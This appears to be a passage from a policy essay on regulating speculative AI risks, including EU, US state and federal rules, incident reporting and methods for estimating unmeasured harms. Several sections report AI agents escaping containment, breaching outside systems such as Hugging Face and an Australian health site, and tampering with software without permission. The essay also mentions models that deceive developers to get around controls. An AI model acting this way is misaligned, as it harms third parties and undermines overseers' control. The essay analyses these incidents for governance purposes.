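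Political attention explains the timing better. A no-deal Brexit had a date and dominated the news, while a possible pandemic had no date and got less coverage. South Korea expanded its testing and isolation facilities after its 2015 MERS outbreak, but Britain, which had one confirmed SARS case and no deaths, made no similar expansion. South Korean officials had both case counts from a recent outbreak and a frightened public, so this comparison can't show whether measurability or attention made the difference.

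Failure of imagination is the weakest of these explanations. British officials had discussed quarantine, contact tracing and border checks in exercises since 2003, so they had imagined most of what they would need, but they had not built it. George Osborne, a former finance minister, did tell the Inquiry that no Western treasury he knew of had planned for people to stay at home for months.

### Blame for false alarms and missed disasters

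When officials act on a danger that never arrives, the public can see the harm done by their response. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States, for example, was followed by cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome and thousands of compensation claims. Officials who ignore such a danger usually face no consequences, so before a disaster, not acting on speculative risks tends to be safer for their careers.

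The 2009 pandemic was milder than experts had feared, and critics soon attacked the WHO for overreacting. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors blamed the "ballyhoo" on the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". Hallett thinks the mild outbreak gave British governments a false sense of security.

A disaster reverses the incentive. Hallett's first set of hearings drew on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses, and she names the health secretaries who kept to the 2011 strategy. In the United States, the 2025 order followed years of argument over whether a laboratory accident in Wuhan had caused Covid-19. Intelligence agencies still disagreed, but politicians now had more to fear from appearing to tolerate the research than from stopping useful work. Memories of the 1918, 1957 and 1968 pandemics had a similar effect on health officials in 1976.

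An agency that restricted a frontier model before any catastrophe would risk the same blame as Sencer if nothing happened.

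## Which AI harms have regulators acted on?

AI regulation is the most direct test of whether accountability demands tilt regulators toward measurable harms, and the European timetable counts against that idea. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine developers who neglect catastrophic risks from frontier models, but EU duties covering hiring software will not apply until December 2027. In the United States, three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks, while a federal court has blocked the best-known state law on discrimination by AI. Agencies that rely on older laws have behaved more as critics of oversight would expect, mostly pursuing harms that someone had already suffered.

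### Europe started with frontier models

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, if providers manage the risks, check their data for bias and keep records. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easy to measure but is only a loose guide to how dangerous a model is.

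The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale dangers that developers must address, including loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers a way to comply. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, based largely on what a model can do, and decide which they will accept. They can do this without knowing how often the harm occurs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

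Most of the high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026. According to the European Commission, an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If accountability demands had set the order, the duties for hiring software would have started first.

The rules were postponed because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, many governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules, and businesses complained about the cost. Bias in hiring can be measured, but regulators still had to wait for an agreed way to check for it. For frontier models, the Commission used the code, a quicker instrument that independent experts drafted in under a year.

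The AI Office supervises a handful of frontier developers, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and involve dozens of national authorities. Rejected applicants could already rely on EU discrimination and data protection law, but no earlier law dealt with AI systems escaping control. The order in which Europe acted therefore doesn't show that it cares more about catastrophes than about discrimination.

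The European Commission's AI Office is small for its task. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But the Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also punish a developer just for refusing a request for information, Stan writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

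The early work of the EU's AI Office suggests that it is willing to act on harms that have not been counted. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question asked whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October, the office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

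### Three states and a stalled discrimination law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026), and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

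SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds measure severity, and the law sets no minimum probability. A developer therefore has to plan for disasters that have never happened, even if nobody knows how likely they are.

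According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

These laws passed partly because they require little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest stalled, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. SB 53 followed the veto of the stricter SB 1047. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously despite a threat from President Trump (Fortune, 2026), so concern about speculative risks was bipartisan.

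Colorado tried to regulate a measurable harm and has had much more trouble. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. President Trump singled out the law in a December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing its law while a lawsuit went ahead.

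Measurable harms can still be hard to regulate, as Colorado's experience and the weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law show. Colorado's law would have affected any business that used AI for an important decision, which gave it far more opponents than a law aimed at a few frontier developers. Liability, the companies' main concern, was also much more immediate, because an employer could expect discrimination claims every year, while a frontier developer may never face a claim over a disaster that kills 50 people.

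### Incidents that the reporting rules can miss

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the legal research group LawAI. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Fischer and Presta describe other cases, including an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox.

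Most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, and none came close to a catastrophe. But they are now recorded as small cases of loss of control, and regulators could study such cases if developers had to report them.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

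- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If an agent escapes and enters another company's computers but is caught before doing much damage, the incident may not fit any of these categories. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

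OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made the RubyGems case public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious" rather narrowly.

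The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Some lawyers argue that the EU cannot investigate them, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when several of these agents escaped.

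California's definition has a similar gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that both SB 53 and the EU Act usually require a report only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has to be reported only if it leads to injury or similar damage. The one exception they identify is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

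Regulators learn slowly about a rare danger if they wait for it to cause harm. Suppose one escape in 100 causes serious harm. If developers report only the harmful ones, regulators will miss 99 escapes on average before they receive the first report. Reports of every escape would soon let regulators estimate how often escapes happen and which safeguards fail, making part of a speculative harm measurable. World Health Organization rules already take this approach to a few diseases. A country must report any case of smallpox, for example, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

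A broader duty would produce more reports to read, and developers could overwhelm a unit of 36 people with trivial ones. Deciding which near misses matter is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues designed a test for incidents that deserve an international response, including a category for near misses. When they tried it on ten cases, it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that developers report near misses, including those during training and internal use, but would reserve independent investigations for the more serious incidents. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

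The same rules also miss some harms that are already common. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A harm of this kind has no starting date and no single event to report. Similarly, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak of a scandal, yet each image would fall far below any threshold. These gaps are consistent with rules leaving out harms that are hard to count, whether or not those harms are remote.

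Legislators have acted on sexual images that AI generates of people without their consent. The EU has banned AI systems that generate them, with effect from 2 December 2026, and a 2025 US law requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Legislators did not need a reliable count of victims to act, because the individual cases were shocking enough.

### The record side by side

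| Law and main target | In force | Responsible body | Action by December 2026 | Does the duty wait for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable harms** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | None; postponed | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI | Due June 2026 | State attorney general | Court blocked enforcement in April 2026 | No |
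| US civil rights and consumer protection laws | For decades | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC); Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Settlements over biased or faulty software; FTC investigation of AI developers | Not always in law, but usually in practice |
| **Speculative harms** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office; over 140 staff, over 40 of them on safety | Information requests; reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Risk assessment: no. Incident reports: mostly yes |
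| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Officials judged the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold | Safety plans: no. Incident reports: mostly yes |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | State authorities | None yet | Incident reports: mostly yes |

Staff numbers are hard to compare because US agencies and state attorneys general handle AI alongside their other work. The table also doesn't show how much each law requires. A developer can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a plan and following it, whereas the EU's high-risk rules will require detailed work on each product.

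### What agencies did with older powers

Federal agencies had no statute written for AI, so they applied general ones. In 2023 the EEOC, which enforces US employment discrimination law, settled with the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000. The company's software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant exposed this by applying twice with different birth dates, which made the case easy to prove. An investigator could run almost the same test on the hiring tool described earlier.

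The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, also chose to act on harms it could prove. In December 2023 it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly matched thousands of customers with suspected shoplifters. The FTC can also act before anyone is harmed, if a practice is "likely to cause" substantial harm to consumers. It came closer to doing so in 2024, when it accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, without showing that anyone had posted one. Two commissioners objected that the case rested on possible misuse, and in December 2025, with one of them now in charge, the FTC cancelled the Rytr settlement.

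No court had ruled against the FTC in that case. A change of leadership was enough to change the outcome, and it has also affected enforcement against measurable harms. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. The hiring tool in the earlier example would normally lead to such a case. The federal government has largely stopped using this kind of evidence, although the harm can be counted as easily as before.

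The White House has preferred promises to rules for frontier models. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent's escape, and bills that would change this are still pending. They add that the main federal hacking statute is poorly suited to such cases because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the intrusion. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord committing them to several layers of controls and audits.

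A day later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency described the subject as dangers to consumers, which its statute covers. State attorneys general took a similar approach. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer protection laws, MLex (2026) reported.

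California went furthest and sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but they concern an attack that happened and statements the company made, so a judge can examine both.

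### A tilt or a missing mandate?

Legislatures took most of the action on speculative AI risks. Their laws do not have to pass arbitrary-and-capricious review, and US courts generally uphold an economic law if legislators could have had any rational reason for it. Agencies using older powers mostly went after harms they could prove. Critics of oversight predict this pattern, but it would also appear if the agencies had no authority over other harms. The FTC protects consumers and the EEOC protects workers, and neither has a mandate to prevent engineered pandemics.

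The Commerce Department is a better test, because it had older powers that could reach speculative risks. In September 2024 it proposed a rule under a 1950 law on defence production that would require developers of the largest models to report quarterly on their training, security and safety tests. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Congress has exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review, so the department's bold use of them fits the view that fear of the courts holds agencies back.

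The comparison is weak evidence for the critics, however, because rivalry with China was a large part of the motive for the export rule. The end of both efforts also fits the political explanation better, since judges and auditors played no part in either decision. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule on his first day back in office. The department never completed that rule, and it abandoned the export rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

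The AI Office is the best evidence that a regulator's mandate affects which harms it acts on. Although it answers to courts and auditors like other EU bodies, it asked developers about containment and outside testing once legislators gave it responsibility for systemic risk. But it has had its powers for only four months and received them just after the Hugging Face attack. Its reported investigations concern hacks that had already happened. Action against a developer whose model had caused no incident would be stronger evidence, especially if the developer then argued in court that the risk was "purely hypothetical".

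Some preference for countable harm remains even in laws written for speculative risks, where the duty to report incidents mostly depends on deaths, injuries or damage. Legislators chose those triggers themselves, so agencies' fear of their overseers cannot be the cause. Gomez and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that people who set thresholds fall back on kinds of harm that already have definitions. Companies facing penalties also have good reason to want a trigger they can check.

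The California lawsuit suggests that work on measurable harms and work on speculative ones compete less than critics of oversight assume. The state is suing over an attack that has already happened, but it alleges that dangerous models were tested in a place they could escape from, and the same failure could lead to something far worse. A court order requiring better containment would make both kinds of harm less likely.

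## What could count as sufficient evidence of an unmeasured risk

To act before a frontier model causes harm, a regulator needs either evidence that courts and auditors will accept in place of a count of past cases, or a statute that demands less proof. Several designs exist, most of them from fields other than AI.

### Standards that apply before anyone is hurt

A statute's wording determines what an agency has to prove. In *Ethyl*, the EPA could restrict lead in petrol without identifying a victim because the Clean Air Act covered fuel additives that "will endanger" health. An AI statute could cover models that "may endanger" the public. The agency would still need evidence of danger, but it would not have to wait for an injury or calculate how often injuries would occur.

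US nuclear law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may when it orders anything beyond that. The commission has never defined the phrase numerically, so whether it may consider cost depends on how it classifies a measure. In 2012, after Fukushima, it ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready for disasters worse than those they were designed to survive. It classified this as adequate protection, so the order did not have to pass a cost-benefit test. The staff had proposed filtered vents as a measure beyond adequate protection, so the vents had to pass that test, and they failed it.

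Congress could require adequate protection against mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, but such vague wording would give an agency unwilling to regulate as much freedom as a willing one. A regulator could declare developers' existing safeguards adequate, and a court that followed *Baltimore Gas* would probably accept that.

A legislature can also make the developer prove safety. Since 1962, US drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Britain took a similar approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a "safety case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that they have identified the major hazards and controlled them. A safety case can cover accidents that have never happened on that platform. A legislature could likewise require the developer of a frontier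 model to explain, before release, why the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, or why its safeguards would stop a novice who tried to use it for that.

No developer can prove safety completely. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is three divided by the number of patients. By the same rule, a developer would need 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show that a model causes one less than once in 10,000 years. Even with ten models running at once, that would take 3,000 years. The regulator must therefore accept argument in place of some of the data, and decide how much. If it asks for too much evidence, the duty becomes a ban and could keep useful models off the market, but if it asks for too little, developers will produce paperwork without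 showing that their models are safe.

### Testing the experts

Agencies without data usually turn to experts, but they rarely check whether the experts' estimates are any good. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a way to check them that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. Each expert answers the questions the agency cares about, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

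Suppose the true value falls outside an expert's 90% range on three of ten calibration questions. A well-calibrated expert would miss at least that many by chance about 7% of the time. The figure is 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more. Cooke's method uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. It multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving uselessly wide ones.

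Suppose expert A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, B scores 0.1 and 2, and C scores 0.0001 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives combined scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0003. If C falls below the cutoff for accuracy, C's answers get no weight, even though C gave confident, narrow ranges. The group estimate then gives A a weight of 71% and B a weight of 29%.

Researchers have used the method in nuclear safety, volcanology and public health. In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species arriving by ship had done to the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. Across 33 studies, only 87 of about 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, and about a fifth of the studies had no such expert. The experts whom colleagues rate most highly do not reliably perform best,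 so reputation is a poor substitute for testing. In a separate analysis, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies, although the analysis compared the two approaches on the same questions that set the weights.

An AI regulator could ask experts to predict the results of capability tests due next month, or the number of security incidents in an unpublished dataset. The earlier survey shows how informative such questions can be, since most participants expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists at troubleshooting. But someone who predicts test scores well may still know little about rare attacks. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how often a safeguard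 will fail than how many people will try to cause a pandemic.

### What 272 experts think

The best-known recent figures come from experts who were not tested in this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

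On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

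Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who are worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have given estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse catastrophe that kills about 800 million people.

The definition of a catastrophe also covers losses of very different sizes. At $13 million per life, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion, which is 130 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected one extremely expensive cyberattack and an expert who expected a pandemic could give the same answer, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance even with safeguards. This may partly reflect the format, since people who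 have to divide 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty.

An agency can still use the study as evidence that many informed people take these dangers seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss a rule as one official's fantasy. The study doesn't show that a particular rule would work. The experts thought that safeguards would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, which would reduce expected losses by $9 billion even at the lowest qualifying loss of $100 billion. But the study did not specify the safeguards, and each expert may have imagined different ones. Adding calibration questions to the next survey would answer part of the objection with little extra work.

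### Writing the disaster first

Scenario methods are useful when it is hard to work out what could go wrong. In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve assumes a recession without saying how likely it is. The US Treasury has similarly asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of terrorist attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

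*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this practice to frontier AI. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to make a nerve agent. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost, taking account of any real incidents. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story and commission another story. If the underwriters gave a $40 billion disaster a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000, it would add $20 million a year to the expected loss, whereas an analyst who considered only past events would count it as zero.

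Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is meant to stop people from overestimating a story's probability because it is frightening. Added detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less likely. If a plot needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole plot has about a 3% chance. The stories can also show where someone could have prevented the disaster, which may be more useful to a regulator than the estimates.

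The Treasury exercise is only a partial precedent. Treasury mainly asks insurers for losses, which they can calculate from the buildings and workers they cover. The AI proposal also needs probabilities, and underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to draw on. An agency could also raise the total by commissioning many overlapping scenarios. British officials made the opposite mistake in pandemic planning when they based their scenario for new diseases on a mild precedent and then treated the scenario's 200 deaths as a forecast. Publishing several scenarios with different death tolls would make both mistakes easier to spot.

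### Measuring what a model can do

Capability tests measure one part of a speculative risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest testing team of any government AI body. It had studied more than 30 leading systems by December 2025 and found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Testers could still get around every model's safeguards.

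AISI tests models' hacking ability with 95 separate puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles in spring 2026. AISI also builds simulated computer networks, in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of the simulations AISI then had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Regulators can't use these tests to distinguish between models that pass all of them.

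AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the February rate, the length would grow about 34-fold in the two years that an agency might take to write a rule. A rule that named a fixed test or score would be out of date before it took effect, so an agency would need the power to change its tests without writing a new rule.

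These tests measure ability rather than harm. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes them as "controlled tests, not real-world use". AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks have lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have. In biology, the computer-based and laboratory studies gave conflicting results, so an agency has reason to test as close to the real task as it safely can.

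Some tests examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That is closer to evidence about loss of control, although a simulation cannot show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

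Heavy reliance on tests could also skew attention among speculative harms toward those that are easier to test. It is much easier to score whether a model broke into a network than whether it would slowly weaken people's control over institutions. Developers judged on network break-ins would have reason to neglect the slower danger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. An agency could limit this by requiring a written assessment of dangers that have no test and by not treating a passed test as proof of safety.

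### Publishing a guess and correcting it

To show how an agency could guess openly, Masur and Posner imagine a factory that starts using a chemical known to cause cancer in rats at very high doses. Some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has studied the effect on people. A safety official wants the factory to provide masks at a cost of $1 million, and a White House economist objects that the proven benefits are zero.

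When asked for her assumptions, the official guesses that 100 workers will be exposed and that each has a 1% chance of dying of cancer. That makes one expected death, and preventing a death is valued at $6 million. She also guesses that half the workers will have ten headaches each. Preventing those, at $20 per headache, adds $10,000. The masks now pass the test easily. Her numbers may be wrong, but they draw on her experience.

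Masur and Posner want four reforms:

- Agencies publish an estimate for every important benefit and say which parts are guesses.
- They set a date, perhaps one or five years later, to check the estimates against new evidence, and amend or repeal rules that no longer pass.
- OIRA tracks how accurate each agency's guesses are and trusts the less reliable agencies less.
- OIRA resolves differences when agencies value the same benefit differently.

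Some critics consider break-even analysis insufficient because an agency that says a benefit is probably large enough to justify a rule's costs has already guessed the benefit's size and should publish that guess.

The closest precedent is the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide. Officials from several agencies agreed on a figure in 2010 and revised it as the models improved. But the figure also changed with the president, from roughly $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump and $190 in a later estimate by Biden's EPA. Part of the change came from new science, and much of it from political choices about discount rates and whether to count harm abroad. Publishing the guesses let outsiders see which assumptions had changed, though it did not prevent the political changes.

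Experience corrects guesses about rare catastrophes very slowly. Suppose an agency thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After five years without one, Bayes' rule still gives the 1% figure a 49% chance of being right. The agency would learn faster by also publishing guesses about more frequent events. If one theory predicted 20 escapes by AI agents a year and another predicted two, a year with 15 reported escapes would all but rule out the second. The link between escapes and catastrophes would remain a guess, but the agency would have shown whether its other predictions deserved trust.

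### When regulators can justify assuming the worst

Masur and Posner would require regulators to quantify everything, but Cass Sunstein thinks regulators sometimes have no sound basis for a number. One possible example, from *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), is the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. In such cases regulators might turn to maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. The rule has had no formal role in US regulation, and in *Maximin* (2020) Sunstein calls it "a terrible idea" in general. But he accepts it when ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the same precaution, and sometimes when a fat tail makes extreme losses unusually likely.

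His 2024 article describes when maximin makes most sense for regulators who can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities:

- The worst outcome under one option is much worse than the worst outcome under the other.
- The possible gains from the two options do not differ hugely.
- Following maximin does not cause extremely large losses.

To apply these conditions, regulators need at least a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another. The first row of this table uses an example from Sunstein, and the other two use invented figures.

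| Decision | Cautious option: best and worst outcome | Other option: best and worst outcome | Do the conditions favour caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a new technology, or allow it | $0 and $0 | Gain of $2 billion; loss of $10 million | No, because the possible loss is small |
| Test a frontier model for three months, or release it now | Gain of $9 billion; loss of $1 billion | Gain of $10 billion; loss of $10 trillion | Yes |
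| Ban frontier models permanently, or allow them | $0 and $0 | Gain of $20 trillion; loss of $10 trillion | No, because the ban gives up too much |

Under plain maximin, regulators would always choose the cautious option. Sunstein's version supports a delay for testing but not a permanent ban, because he gives weight to possible "miracles" such as medical breakthroughs. His version also partly answers Phillips-Robins's objection that maximin would block any useful drug with a remote chance of disaster.

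This is only a partial answer. The second row holds only if testing would catch the danger. If a catastrophe could still follow testing, maximin could not distinguish between the options. Sunstein also points out that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend all its money on the first few and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain.

### Which designs would survive in court

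Since *Loper Bright*, a clear statute from Congress would help an agency most. When OSHA regulated benzene, it in effect tried to shift the burden of proof to industry on its own, and lost in court. If Congress required safety cases from AI developers, a regulator could reject a poor one without proving that the model was dangerous, though it would still have to explain what was missing.

Capability tests are the best evidence for the reasoning stage of review. An agency could connect them directly to its rule, as *State Farm* requires, provided it also discussed contrary results. In Europe, they would help a regulator show that a risk was not "purely hypothetical" under *Pfizer*. They would give stronger support to a rule on biological weapons or hacking than to one on loss of control, where the link between a test and a disaster is less clear.

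Courts would probably accept expert estimates as support for the kind of cautious assumptions that the benzene opinion allows. Calibration scores would help an agency explain why it trusted some experts over others. An agency that cited only the Delphi figures would be vulnerable in court, because a developer's lawyers would point to the much lower tournament forecasts.

Agencies can rely on scenarios most safely when a statute requires them, as one passed by Congress does for banks. Without such a statute, scenarios could justify requiring companies to prepare or report, but a company facing a heavier restriction would ask, as MetLife did, why the agency had assumed the disaster instead of showing how it might happen.

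The legal risk of publishing a guess depends on whether judges are as lenient as they were in *Investment Company Institute* or as strict as they were in *Business Roundtable*. An agency could reduce this risk by labelling its guesses as guesses, giving ranges, and showing that the rule would still be reasonable if the main guess were several times too high.

Maximin would be the hardest to defend as the only reason for a rule. It ignores probability, but the benzene test requires a significant risk, and even under *Ethyl* an agency must consider probability and severity together. If an agency had already shown a credible danger, Sunstein's conditions could still help it explain why it chose a short delay for testing over immediate release. If its statute required the least burdensome rule, as the old asbestos law did, the agency would also have to show that a shorter delay or a simple reporting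 duty would not give enough protection.

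## Who could decide, and to whom they would answer

Any body responsible for regulating speculative AI harms should be able to act before anyone has measured the harm, and other people should be able to check its decisions, correct them and take its powers away.

It is easy to pass only one part of this test. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Officials acted before a catastrophe, but Congress had passed no law for frontier models setting out what evidence officials needed, how long a restriction could last or how a company could appeal. Official reports on catastrophic risk usually have the opposite problem, because anyone can criticise them but they don't stop anything.

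### A committee with a standing duty

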